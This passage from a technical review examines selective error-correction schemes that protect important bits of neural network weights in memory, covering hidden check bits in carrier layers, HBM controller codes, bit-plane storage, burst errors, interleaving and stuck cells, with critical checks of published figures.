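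Weights of 32 steps or more do need those positions, and their share varies by network. Guan and colleagues counted 0.3% of the weights in ResNet-18 as this large, but 4.8% in SqueezeNet. If these weights are spread evenly, about 3% of ResNet-18's blocks contain at least one, compared with a third of SqueezeNet's.

Lee and Yang report that, on average, networks kept their accuracy at BERs 122.5 times as high as with weight nulling and 15.1 times as high as with the in-place code. The second figure is about what the extra correction should bring. A 64-bit block is about as likely to have two or more flips at a BER of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ as three or more at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 15 times as high. The advantage shrinks as errors become more common. Starting from a BER of $10^{-4}$, the same calculation gives a factor of about eight.

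E3-CODE, published by Kamineni and colleagues in 2026, also avoids retraining. According to *SANAI*, which has two of the same authors, E3-CODE stores check bits next to the data they protect and treats every layer and bit plane alike. *SANAI* compares these methods under bursts of errors. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained, averaged over eight combinations of network and task. E3-CODE-H is the stronger version of E3-CODE.

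| Method | BER 1.5% | BER 3% | BER 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight nulling | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| Value-aware parity | 98% | 94% | 58% |
| E3-CODE | 99% | 97% | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| SANAI | 99% | 99% | 97% |

At a BER of 1.5%, E3-CODE-H was within 0.4 percentage points of normal accuracy on all eight combinations, so embedding its check bits can have reduced accuracy only slightly. At a BER of 6%, its accuracy on EfficientNet-B0, a compact classifier with 1,000 classes, fell from 77.0% to 64.0%, a drop that the averages don't show.

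The table is less useful for ranking the methods. These rates are not comparable with BERs for independent flips, because bursts can leave many codewords untouched. Every row except SANAI's repeats results that Kamineni and colleagues obtained on their own, less accurate networks. Some of the weight-nulling scores are also near 0% on a ten-class task, where guessing would give 10%. The most important difference is that E3-CODE keeps its check bits in the weights under attack, while SANAI keeps them in layers that its main tests leave free of errors.

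### SANAI's check bits in other layers

SANAI protects only the layers that its fault-injection probes rank as fragile, and hides their check bits in the low-order bits of more robust layers, which it calls carriers. With INT8 weights and four protected bits per weight, it works as follows:

1. The encoder takes the top four bits of 12 weights, which makes 48 data bits. From the weight 19 (00010011) it takes 0001.
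2. A BCH code that can correct 12 flips produces 88 check bits.
3. The encoder writes the check bits into the lowest five bits of 18 carrier weights, after scrambling them with a secret key. A carrier holding 83 (01010011) that has to end in 01100 becomes 76 (01001100).
4. When the network loads, the decoder collects the check bits, corrects the top four bits of the 12 weights and leaves their other bits as they are.

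Errors in the uncorrected low bits can still move a protected weight by up to 15 steps. For some classifiers, SANAI protects only three bits per weight, so a codeword covers 16 weights.

Eleven of the 88 check bits appear to do nothing. SANAI shortens a 127-bit code that has 50 data bits and 77 check bits, and shortening a code does not add check bits. The extra 11 probably come from using the general bound of $mt$ check bits, which is 84 here, and rounding up to 88 bits to fill whole bytes. SANAI's weaker code is consistent with this, since its 28 check bits are stored as 32.

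The scheme needs no retraining. Its accuracy under independent flips in the protected layers was as follows.

| Network | Classes | Weights protected | No errors | BER 6% | BER 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 19% | 95.09% | 94.54% | 93.06% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 100 | 30% | 62.86% | 61.96% | 53.22% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 41% | 82.83% | 82.41% | 80.88% |
| MaxViT-T | 1,000 | 41% | 88.14% | 88.05% | 87.55% |
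| Swin-T | 1,000 | 40% | 86.61% | 85.42% | 83.44% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 44% | 85.59% | 85.28% | 77.89% |

*SANAI* overstates its results when it summarises them as accuracy within about one percentage point of normal at BERs up to 12%, for both vision and language models. Of the 13 combinations of classifier and task in its main list, five lost between 2 and almost 10 points at a BER of 12%, and the other eight lost 1.3 points or less. The absolute scores on the 1,000-class task also look high. *SANAI* gives 76.1% for an INT8 ResNet-18 with standard published weights, whereas Guan and colleagues measured 69.1% for one from the same software library. An easier or smaller set of test images would explain the difference.

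The language models faced BERs of at most 8%. SANAI protected 40% of their weights.

| Model | Perplexity, no errors | Perplexity, BER 6% | Perplexity, BER 8% | MMLU, no errors | MMLU, BER 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.9 | 61.1 | 1,909 | – | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.81 | 11.89 | 12.35 | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.36 | 10.74 | 11.73 | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.72 | 7.72 | 7.74 | 77.9% | 51.9% |
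| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.95 | 7.95 | 8.04 | – | – |

Without protection, perplexity was in the hundreds or far higher at every BER tested. For the larger models, protection preserved perplexity better than MMLU scores. At a BER of 6%, protected Qwen2.5-7B had exactly its normal perplexity but lost 26 percentage points on MMLU. *SANAI* explains that in the MMLU runs some of the check bits did not fit in the carriers, so the encoder put them in the protected layers, where they were exposed to errors. It therefore calls the MMLU scores conservative. They may be more realistic than the perplexity results, since errors would also affect the check bits in most memories.

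### Errors in the carriers

Most of SANAI's results assume that the carriers contain no errors. Only the 48 data bits of each codeword can then flip, and the code can correct 12 errors, which is ample. If the carriers have the same BER as the protected layers, the check bits can flip too, which makes a large difference at a BER of 12%.

| Bits exposed to errors | Expected flips | Codewords with more than 12 flips |
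|---|---|---|
| 48 data bits | 5.8 | 0.35% |
| 48 data bits and 77 working check bits | 15.0 | 75% |
| All 136 stored bits | 16.3 | 84% |

At a 12% BER with every bit exposed, the average codeword has more flips than the code can correct. *SANAI* derives a rule that codewords survive reliably only while the BER is below the share of bits the code can correct, which is 12 out of 127, or 9.4%. Its results at 12% exceed that limit and are possible only because the check bits are free of errors. At 6%, about 4% of fully exposed codewords would fail if only the 77 working check bits count, so the scheme could still be useful.

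*SANAI* reports only one test with errors in the carriers, in which ResNet-18 kept 89.3% accuracy at a BER of 12%. This result is hard to explain, because the unprotected network's accuracy is already at chance at a BER of 8%. If three-quarters of the codewords fail to decode and keep their errors, about 10% of the supposedly protected bits are still wrong after decoding.

That result came from scattering the check bits across the carriers; storing them in order gave only 78.8%. But when every bit flips independently with the same probability, scattering cannot change how many flips a codeword receives. The gap suggests that the errors in the carriers were clustered, or that they reached fewer of the check bits than the description implies. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence that the scheme works at 12% when the whole memory is unreliable.

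*SANAI* justifies its assumption that the carriers are free of errors by pointing to low-voltage memory and Rowhammer attacks, where errors can be confined to one region. For low-voltage memory, this undermines the case for the code. The carriers hold 60% to 80% of the weights in the main tests, and a designer who can keep that much memory free of errors could store the fragile layers there instead of protecting them with a code. The assumption makes more sense for an attacker who targets the fragile layers and leaves the carriers alone.

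### What the carriers lose

*SANAI* states that hiding check bits moves each carrier weight by at most one low-bit step, but this is true only for one hidden bit per weight, and the experiments allow five. Five bits have 32 possible patterns, so the nearest value with the right pattern can be 16 steps away. The typical change is about nine steps, which in effect leaves the carrier with only its top three bits.

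This matters more when each carrier weight has to hold more check bits. The ten-class ResNet-18 has about 1.3 check bits per carrier weight, so an encoder that spread them evenly would change most weights by no more than a step or two. The networks with 1,000 classes need almost five bits from every carrier, which would leave about 60% of their weights with three-bit precision and no retraining to compensate.

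Storing check bits in the weights probably affects accuracy. Yet *SANAI* reports exactly 82.83% for an error-free ResNet-50 in six configurations that store very different numbers of check bits. Perhaps the researchers measured the error-free accuracy before storing the bits. Anyone using the scheme should measure it afterwards.

The check bits also become wrong when training changes the bits they protect, and the encoder then has to compute new ones. In *SANAI*'s tests, the check bits survived ten rounds of further training at the two lower learning rates because the carrier weights moved by less than half a step, which left the stored integers in those layers unchanged.

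The decoding described so far runs in software. SANAI also has a small circuit that checks weights as an accelerator reads them. The circuit uses another code, with 14 check bits in the lowest bits of every 16 weights, and adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area. It only detects errors, and the software corrects them. Correcting them in the circuit would need a buffer as large as the whole weight file. The code can also correct at most two flips, and in tests with three, the decoder miscorrected 47% of the blocks.

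### The limit on protected weights

The carriers limit how much of a network SANAI can protect. With $K$ protected bits per weight, each protected weight needs $\frac{88}{48}K$ check bits, and each carrier weight offers five. If a share $\rho$ of the weights is protected, the check bits fit only when

$$\rho \times \tfrac{88}{48}K \;\le\; 5\,(1-\rho)$$

*SANAI* gives the resulting ceiling as about 48%. This figure is correct for three protected bits per weight but not for four, the setting used for all the language models and most of the 1,000-class networks.

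| Protected bits per weight | Check bits per protected weight | Ceiling | Ceiling without the 11 idle bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 47.6% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 7.3 | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 9.2 | 35.3% | 38.4% |

In the tests on 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 and MaxViT-T, with four protected bits and 40.9% of their weights protected, are slightly over the limit. ViT-B/16, with five protected bits and 43.5% of its weights protected, is well over it. By this formula, nearly 30% of its check bits have to go into the low-order bits of the protected layers, where they are exposed to errors. That may be one reason it lost almost eight percentage points at a BER of 12%. Dropping the idle bits would bring the first two networks under the limit with no downside.

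### Weights with fewer bits

Hidden check bits become harder to fit as weights get shorter. The lowest bit of an INT4 weight changes its value by a sixteenth of the range, as much as the fifth-lowest bit of an INT8 weight, so there are few unimportant bits to overwrite. Larger rounding errors also make more layers fragile. *SANAI* estimates that the check bits needed rise from 13% of the network's bits in INT8 to 70% in INT4, while the space for them falls from 62% to 18%. INT6 worked for a ten-class ResNet-18, which kept 93.6% accuracy at a BER of 12% with 53% of its weights protected, but the check bits did not fit for the 1,000-class task.

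These limits apply to a code with nearly two check bits for every data bit. A weaker code could still fit in INT4 weights. SECDED on the top two bits of 32 weights covers 64 data bits and needs eight check bits, so only one weight in four would lose its lowest bit. The in-place method could also work in principle, because a 64-bit block holds 16 INT4 weights and only seven of them would need a redundant second bit. Guan and colleagues leave such formats to future work and warn that shorter weights may have fewer redundant bits. Either code would suit memory with a BER around $10^{-4}$ or less. At error rates of several percent, INT4 weights need separate memory for their check bits.

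## Arrange the protected bits in memory

A selective code has to gather the important bits of many weights and leave out the rest, wherever the check bits are stored. This is awkward because memory hardware delivers data in whole blocks. A program can't address anything smaller than a byte, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside AI processors transfers 32 bytes at a time. In the usual layout, each block holds complete weights, so important and unimportant bits arrive together.

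### Storing by bit plane

The remedy is to store the weights by bit plane, with all the bits of one position next to each other. In the table, each column is one of eight BF16 weights, and each row is a bit plane that fills one byte.

| Byte | Bit | 0.0107 | −0.0234 | 0.0039 | −0.0059 | 0.0313 | 0.0137 | −0.0098 | 0.0020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
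| 2 | 128s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 64s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 32s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 16s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 8s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 4s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 2s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Top fraction bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
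| 11 | Second fraction bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | Third fraction bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13–16 | Four lowest fraction bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary storage writes this table column by column. Each weight takes two bytes. One holds the sign and seven exponent bits, and the other holds the last exponent bit and the fraction, so all 16 bytes contain exponent bits. Bit-plane storage writes the table row by row, so the exponents fill bytes 2 to 9, and the three most dangerous bits of each weight fill bytes 2, 6 and 7.

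In a block of 256 weights, each bit plane fills one 32-byte HBM transfer, and the block takes 16 transfers. A code that covers only the exponent processes eight of them.

Reading one weight in this layout takes all 16 transfers, or 512 bytes, instead of one. This hardly matters when the processor reads whole weight matrices in order, as it usually does in inference, but it slows scattered reads. The layout also puts the same bit of neighbouring weights side by side, which changes how a burst of errors damages them.

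Engineers already use bit planes for other purposes. *Reimagining Memory Access for LLM Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used them to compress data. Compression works well on planes that hardly vary, such as bytes 2 to 5 in the table. *BitNest* (2026) splits 8-bit weights into two 4-bit halves and stores them separately. A quick draft version of the model reads only the upper halves, and the full model reads both.

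### Long codewords for cheaper memory

HBM costs five to ten times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, partly because manufacturers have to meet strict limits on errors. In July 2025, Xie and colleagues proposed using cheaper HBM with many more errors and moving error correction from the memory chips to the processor's memory controller, which can use much longer codewords. With the same proportion of check symbols, lengthening a Reed–Solomon codeword from 32 bytes to 2 kilobytes (KB) raises the BER it can tolerate by more than five orders of magnitude.

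A long codeword is wasteful if the processor wants only 32 bytes of it. The design therefore adds a quick check to each 32-byte chunk:

1. The controller gives every chunk a two-byte cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which can detect errors but not correct them. The HBM interface already has room for these two bytes.
2. It combines many chunks into one Reed–Solomon codeword, adds chunks of check symbols, and spreads them all across the memory's parallel channels.
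3. For a small read, it fetches only the requested chunks. If their CRCs pass, it delivers the data. If one fails, it fetches and decodes the whole codeword.
4. For a long sequential read, it skips the CRCs and decodes every codeword, since it has to fetch them anyway.
5. For a small write, it reads the old data and the old check symbols, and works out how the check symbols should change.

The last step works because the code is linear. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the data, the result of adding the old and new versions without carrying ($\oplus$). It is zero wherever nothing changed. If $c$ stands for the old check symbols and $E(\Delta)$ for the check symbols of $\Delta$, the new check symbols are

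$$c' = c \oplus E(\Delta)$$ The controller does not need to read the unchanged chunks, unless a CRC fails.

A chunk and its CRC total 272 bits, so 2.7% of single-chunk reads require the whole codeword at a BER of $10^{-4}$, and 24% do at $10^{-3}$.

Xie and colleagues simulated DeepSeek R1, a language model with 670 billion weights, with 1% of memory accesses at random addresses. Without errors, it generated 18.51 tokens per second. At a BER of $10^{-3}$, it generated 14.51 tokens per second with 2 KB codewords (78% of the error-free speed) and 12.05 with 256-byte codewords.

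Throughput depends heavily on how much of the access is random. At the same BER, 2 KB codewords gave 18.05 tokens per second with purely sequential access but only 7.31 with 10% random access. Codewords of 64 bytes gave 13.90 with sequential access and 13.64 with 10% random access. The researchers recommend 256 to 512 bytes for mixed access, although 256-byte codewords gave only 11.87 in the 10% test.

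### Coding only the exponent planes

The controller can also limit the code to chosen bit planes, leaving the others with neither CRCs nor Reed–Solomon protection. If the code covers a share $\gamma$ of the planes, the decoder needs roughly $\gamma$ times as much circuitry as it would to cover them all. Protecting only the eight exponent bits of BF16 gives a $\gamma$ of 0.5.

In a simulation of Llama-3.1-8B, exponent-only coding left more of the memory's bandwidth for useful data.

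| BER | Codeword length | Useful bandwidth, exponent only | Useful bandwidth, every bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 64 bytes | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 2 KB | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 256 bytes | 98.2% | 90.4% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 64 bytes | 93.5% | 80.9% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 2 KB | 95.7% | 89.0% |

These percentages probably exclude the CRC bytes, since counting two bytes in every 34 would limit full coding to 94.1%. The gain is largest with short codewords and many errors. With 2 KB codewords, which the design needs most at high error rates, the gain is about four to seven percentage points.

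The summary of the July design reports the 78% speed together with accuracy of at least 97% of normal on PIQA and 94% on MMLU, but the accuracy figures come from separate tests on smaller models, and the 94% applies only to errors in the fraction. Coding only the exponent also leaves the sign unprotected, and sign flips lowered MMLU accuracy more than fraction flips did. Adding the sign plane would raise $\gamma$ only from 0.50 to 0.56, so protecting both the sign and the exponent looks like a better default.

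### Two redesigns of the memory controller

In the July design, one flipped bit in a small read can force the controller to fetch a whole codeword. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, December 2025) replaces the CRC with a short Reed–Solomon code, whose four check bytes can correct up to two wrong bytes in a chunk. At a BER of $10^{-4}$, about 2.8% of chunks contain an error, but only 3.6 in a million need the long code.

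When the short code cannot repair a chunk, it marks the chunk as an erasure, which is an error whose position is known. An erasure takes one check symbol to repair, whereas an error in an unknown position takes two. The long decoder also does not have to locate the errors, the step that takes the most computation.

This protection uses bandwidth even when there are no errors. Llama-3.1-8B ran at 110.1 tokens per second, compared with 139.3 on ordinary HBM, because the processor also has to fetch the check bytes. At a BER of $10^{-3}$, it still ran at 109.8 tokens per second.

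Selective coding remained an option. Coding only half of the planes raised the error-free speed from 110.1 to 122.8 tokens per second, about the gain expected from halving the check bytes. PIQA accuracy was 98.4% of normal at a BER of $10^{-5}$ and 95.3% at $10^{-3}$. There are no MMLU results for this option, though MMLU was the test that revealed the damage from sign flips.

A more serious weakness of the four-byte code is that the decoder can miscorrect a chunk with three wrong bytes without reporting an error. A rough count suggests that this happens to about 0.8% of three-byte errors. At a BER of $10^{-3}$, about one chunk in 40,000 would then contain undetected errors, or some 12,000 chunks each time the processor reads an 8-billion-weight BF16 model. The published failure rates do not appear to include these errors.

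*REACH* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the next version, fixes this with six check bytes per chunk. The short code still corrects two wrong bytes, but it also always flags three or four. The controller leaves the long code's check symbols in memory until it needs them, and repairing a chunk takes 71 additional reads. The researchers estimate that the design keeps 99.97% of its error-free speed at a BER of $10^{-4}$ and 80.2% at $10^{-3}$.

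| Version | Check on each 32-byte chunk | Speed at a BER of $10^{-3}$ | Selective coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 bytes, detects errors | 78% of its own error-free speed | Yes |
| December 2025 | 4 bytes, corrects two wrong bytes | 79% of ordinary HBM without errors | Optional |
| September 2026 | 6 bytes, corrects two and flags three or four | 80% of its own error-free speed | No |

The December paper presented memory with a BER of $10^{-3}$ as usable. In the September version, Xie and colleagues treat that rate as a stress test, because up to 4.2% of the tokens from a 32-billion-weight model could be affected by an error that the controller detects but cannot correct. The design also needs modified memory chips to store and send the six extra bytes. Storing 71 gigabytes (GB) of data takes 95 GB of physical memory, so the chips would have to be more than 25% cheaper per byte to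 save money.

The September design codes every bit. The paper gives no reason for dropping selective coding, but the new layout makes it less attractive because the memory reserves six check bytes beside every chunk, and leaving a plane uncoded would not free that space. All three sets of performance results come from models and simulations, since nobody has built the hardware.

### How the decoder knows what to protect

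A decoder for selective protection needs a map of which bits the code covers. The simplest map is a fixed rule for each number format, such as "code the exponent of every BF16 weight". Huang and colleagues use masks that can select different bits in each layer. Finer maps take up more memory. The last column below assumes a model with 8 billion BF16 weights, which occupy 16 GB, and 224 weight matrices with one mask each.

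| Form of map | Unit cost | Storage for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule per format | None | None |
| Mask per layer | 16 bits per matrix | 448 bytes |
| Tag in the memory address | Spare address bits | No extra data storage |
| Tag per cache line | 3 bits per 128 bytes (0.29%) | 47 megabytes (MB) |
| Flag per weight | 1 bit per weight (6.25%) | 1 GB |
| Mask per weight | 16 bits per weight (100%) | 16 GB |

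Ko and colleagues' RangeGuard puts a four-bit tag in the physical memory address to choose a protection method for each region. The tag fits because physical addresses have more bits than today's memories need. The operating system sets the tag, and the memory controller reads it along with the address.

Mubarik and colleagues attach a three-bit tag to each 128-byte cache line, the block that a processor's on-chip memory handles as a unit. One bit gives the size of the numbers, and the other two select how many fraction bits to leave unprotected. Three bits may not be enough, because they can distinguish only eight combinations of format and protection, and the design has 10 to 12. For example, BF16 and FP16 numbers are the same size, so the size bit doesn't distinguish them. A fourth bit would raise the overhead to 0.39%.

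A one-bit flag per weight takes almost as much memory as protecting the sign and exponent of every BF16 weight with SECDED, which adds about 7%. For INT8 weights, the flags add 12.5%, the same as protecting every bit with SECDED. When few weights need protection, a list of their positions takes less memory than flags. Each position in an 8-billion-weight model takes 33 bits, so listing 1% of the weights takes 330 MB, and the list is smaller than the flags up to about 3%. Guan and colleagues avoid both flags and lists by retraining the network so that large weights appear only in every eighth position.

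Flexible maps also need more circuitry when the bits are not stored by plane. Mubarik and colleagues use tags that select from a few fixed wiring patterns. In their comparison, a circuit that could send any bit anywhere took up 50 times the area. In a bit-plane layout, the controller only needs to pick whole chunks.

The map needs its own protection because one error in it can affect many weights. Suppose each of a layer's SECDED codewords combines 64 bits from several planes, and one bit of the layer's mask flips. The decoder then collects the wrong bits for every codeword. The resulting syndromes are close to random, and 72 of the 256 possible syndromes indicate a single-bit error, so the decoder would miscorrect about 28% of the codewords and report errors in nearly all the others. A wrong cache-line tag affects only one line, but that line can hold 64 BF16 numbers.

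Protecting small maps takes little extra memory. Three copies of every layer mask in the example take 1,344 bytes. Giving each cache-line tag its own SECDED code would raise the overhead from 0.29% to 0.68%. Putting 21 tags in one codeword would keep the overhead to 0.33%, but changing any tag would then require updating the shared check bits.

### Safer cells for important bits

A designer can store the important bits in more reliable memory cells instead of adding check bits. The usual cell in on-chip memory (SRAM) has six transistors and uses the same wires for reading and writing, which causes errors at low voltage. An eight-transistor cell has a separate wire for reading. According to *Exposing the Robustness and Vulnerability of Hybrid 8T-6T SRAM Memory Architectures* (2020), low voltage hardly affects this cell, but it takes up more space.

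*Significance Driven Hybrid 8T-6T SRAM for Energy-Efficient Synaptic Storage* (2016) combines six-transistor and eight-transistor memory cells. With six-transistor cells alone, engineers could lower the voltage from 0.95 to 0.75 volts before the network lost more than 0.5% of its accuracy. Moving the top three or four bits of each weight to eight-transistor cells let them lower it by another 0.1 volts. Switching energy varies with the square of the voltage, so this further reduction should save about 25%, ignoring the larger size of the eight-transistor cells. The number of protected bits can't be changed after the chip is made.

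For activations and running sums, Mubarik and colleagues use two voltages instead of two kinds of cell. Each 136-bit memory word holds 128 data bits and eight check bits. For BF16, 96 of these bits stay at the normal voltage, including every sign, exponent and check bit. The other 40, which are the five lowest fraction bits of each of the eight numbers, run at a lower voltage with a BER of about $10^{-4}$. For FP16 and FP32, 32 bits run at the lower voltage.

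They estimate that this reduces the energy of a BF16 read by about 17%, and of an FP16 or FP32 read by 14%, before counting the level shifters needed for signals that cross between the two voltages. The level shifters use 16 femtojoules per BF16 read, or 2.1% of the memory's energy, which implies that a read takes about 760 femtojoules in total. The net saving is only 6.3 femtojoules, or 0.8% of that total. The 17% presumably refers to a smaller total, such as the energy of the memory cells alone.

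The second voltage also adds about 4% to the memory's area. Mubarik and colleagues write that the energy savings make up for the extra area, but the chip is still larger. Level shifters outside the memory block would use 200 femtojoules per read, far more than the scheme saves.

These figures come from simulation. The energy estimate assumes a drop from 1.8 to 1.2 volts in an old 130-nanometre process, while the area estimate is a projection to 7 nanometres. Modern chips already run below 1.2 volts, so a similar cut may not be possible. Without measurements from a real chip, it is unclear whether the scheme would save a useful amount of energy.

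### Sending weights over a radio link

Unequal protection can also help when a device receives its neural network by radio. *AirNet* (Jankowski, Gündüz and Mikolajczyk, 2022) gives the example of a car that downloads a network trained for the area it is entering. Sending the 15 million FP32 weights of an image classifier over an ordinary mobile connection with a weak signal would take about 30 seconds.

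AirNet sends each weight as the strength of a radio signal instead of converting it to bits, so noise on the link slightly changes the weight. It adds similar noise during training so that the network learns to tolerate it. It also removes less useful parts of the network until it is smaller than the link allows, and uses the spare capacity to protect the layers most sensitive to noise.

The simplest protection is to transmit a weight $n$ times and have the receiver average the copies, which reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of $n$. Another method maps each weight to a point on a spiral and sends the point's two coordinates, which protects the weight better than sending it twice.

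Jankowski and colleagues score each layer to choose which ones to expand. The score is the strongest curvature of the loss in that layer, divided by the sum of the layer's squared weights and by the number of signals already assigned to each weight. They expand the layer with the highest score and repeat until they have used all the capacity. Dividing by the number of signals prevents all the capacity from going to one sensitive layer.

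When the signal was weak, the basic version never quite matched the classifier's original accuracy on small colour photographs. The version with spiral coding for the sensitive layers matched it at about 8 million signals. A smaller network with extra protection for its sensitive layers therefore worked better than a larger one that used the whole link for weights.

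## Test against bursts, permanent faults and deliberate flips

Most published results for selective codes come from tests in which each bit flips independently. In real memory, one fault may hit several neighbouring cells, a worn-out cell may return the same wrong value on every read, and an attacker may choose which bits to flip. Protection that works well against independent flips can fail in any of these cases, so a designer has to test each one separately.

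### Bursts

A burst can defeat the majority vote proposed by Ahmadilivani and colleagues. Their method keeps two copies of each weight's top exponent bit in its two lowest fraction bits, which normally sit side by side. If one particle flips both copies, they outvote the correct original and the decoder changes the top exponent bit. This turns two harmless fraction errors into the most damaging error a weight can have.

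Their fault injections used only independent flips, which make this failure look extremely rare. At a BER of $10^{-6}$, the vote would fail in about three weights in a trillion. With Hassan and Rehman's mix of faults, 3% of which hit two or three adjacent bits, it would fail in about four weights in 100 million, over 10,000 times as often. The top exponent bit would still be about 26 times safer than with no protection, and storing the two copies in different weights would restore most of the lost benefit.

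Ordinary codes have the same weakness, and bursts matter most when the BER is low. At a BER of $10^{-6}$, a 72-bit SECDED codeword is about 800 times as likely to have more errors than it can correct under the same mix as under independent flips. At $10^{-4}$ the factor is only about nine, because independent flips fall in the same codeword more often.

With selective protection, a burst can also start in an unprotected bit and extend into a protected one. Mubarik and colleagues repeated their bit-position tests with bursts of two and three adjacent flips, again mostly in intermediate results rather than weights. The table gives the number of low bits that were safe for every model.

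| Format | Single flips | Two-bit bursts | Three-bit bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| BF16 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| FP32 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

The numbers fall because a burst that begins at the highest safe bit also hits the bit above it. The designer may not have to protect more bits, since a two-bit burst across the boundary puts only one flip in the codeword, which the code can correct, but a three-bit burst can put two there. Bursts at the low end of a stored number are more dangerous if the memory stores numbers one after another, because the lowest fraction bit of one is then next to the sign bit of the next. A three-bit burst there can hit an unprotected bit, a sign bit and a top exponent bit.

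### Interleaving

The usual remedy is interleaving, which stores the bits of different codewords in alternating cells. Below, codewords A, B and C have four bits each, and one fault flips cells 6, 7 and 8 (in bold).

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | **B2** | **B3** | **B4** | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
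| Interleaved | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | **C2** | **A3** | **B3** | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |

If the codewords are stored in order, codeword B has three wrong bits, and a decoder that can correct one flip per codeword fails. If their bits are interleaved, each codeword has one wrong bit, and the same decoder corrects all three.

Mubarik and colleagues compared this with a BCH code that corrects two flips.

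| Design | Two-bit bursts corrected | Three-bit bursts corrected | Circuit area, relative to BCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED | 0% | 0% | About 25% |
| SECDED, two codewords interleaved | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| SECDED, three codewords interleaved | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| BCH | 100% | 52% | 100% |

They recommend interleaving two codewords by default and three where radiation is severe. Interleaving rearranges the wires without adding logic, so the larger circuit area presumably comes from decoding several codewords at once.

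The zeros for plain SECDED conflict with another simulation in the same paper, where plain SECDED corrected 52% of two-bit bursts, 28% of three-bit bursts and 2% of eight-bit bursts. The rate roughly halves with each extra cell, as it would if each extra cell had an even chance of keeping its correct value. Interleaving corrected every burst of up to eight bits in that simulation, so the results support interleaving whichever simulation is right.

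Storing weights by bit plane gives this benefit only if each codeword takes its bits from many planes. If a codeword runs along a single plane, as it can when the code covers only the exponent planes, all the flips in a burst fall in that codeword and hit the same important bit of neighbouring weights.

The burst results for *SANAI* need checking. For ResNet-18 on the ten-class task, accuracy at BERs of 3%, 6% and 12% was 94.7%, 94.5% and 93.1% under bursts, and 94.66%, 94.54% and 93.06% under independent flips. The three results for ResNet-50 also match after rounding. Results from two different fault models are unlikely to match six times by chance, so the burst runs may have used independent flips. If they did, they are not evidence of resistance to bursts.

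### Cells stuck at 0 or 1

A stuck cell causes an error only when the correct bit has the other value, so the harm depends on which value it is stuck at. For normally distributed BF16 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effects are roughly as follows.

| Bit | Cell stuck at 0 | Cell stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 50% chance of reversing the sign | 50% chance of reversing the sign |
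| 128s | No effect | Multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$ |
| 64s or 32s | Reduces the weight to almost zero | Almost never any effect |
| 8s | 70% chance of dividing the weight by 256 | 30% chance of multiplying it by 256 |
| 4s | 29% chance of dividing the weight by 16 | 71% chance of multiplying it by 16 |

Exponent cells stuck at 1 are more dangerous than those stuck at 0, because they enlarge weights instead of shrinking them. Mubarik and colleagues found the same for intermediate results. When the lowest exponent bit of FP16 was stuck at 1, perplexity rose by 5% with 0.1% of the numbers affected, and thirtyfold with 5% affected. The same bit stuck at 0 did no harm at any rate they tested. The low fraction bits were harmless whether stuck at 0 or 1.

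Their result for the sign bit also depends heavily on the stuck value. A sign stuck at 0 could raise perplexity more than 1,500-fold, while a sign stuck at 1 raised it by less than 10%. They explain that attention scores are mostly negative or close to zero, so forcing them all to be positive changes them far more than forcing them all to be negative. This difference probably does not apply to weights, which are positive about as often as negative, so neither stuck value should be much worse than the other.

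Nguyen and colleagues found that an FP32 ResNet-18 fell to chance accuracy once the error rate from stuck memory cells passed $2 \times 10^{-6}$. To reduce the damage, their method rearranges each block of 16 weights before writing it. It tries 16 different orders, each with or without inverting the bits, and with or without moving the ten highest bits of each weight to the low end. It keeps the arrangement in which the stuck cells change the weights least and records the choice in six extra bits, which add 1.17% to the block.

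With this method, ResNet-18's classification error stayed below 10% up to a fault rate of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Without protection, the error began to rise steeply at $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Another scheme, which records the position and correct value of one faulty cell per block, worked up to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with almost twice the overhead. The gains were much smaller for INT8 networks on a 1,000-class task, where the method increased the tolerable fault rate by a factor of 12 to 29. Each chip also needs its own arrangement, because the stuck cells are in different places on each chip.

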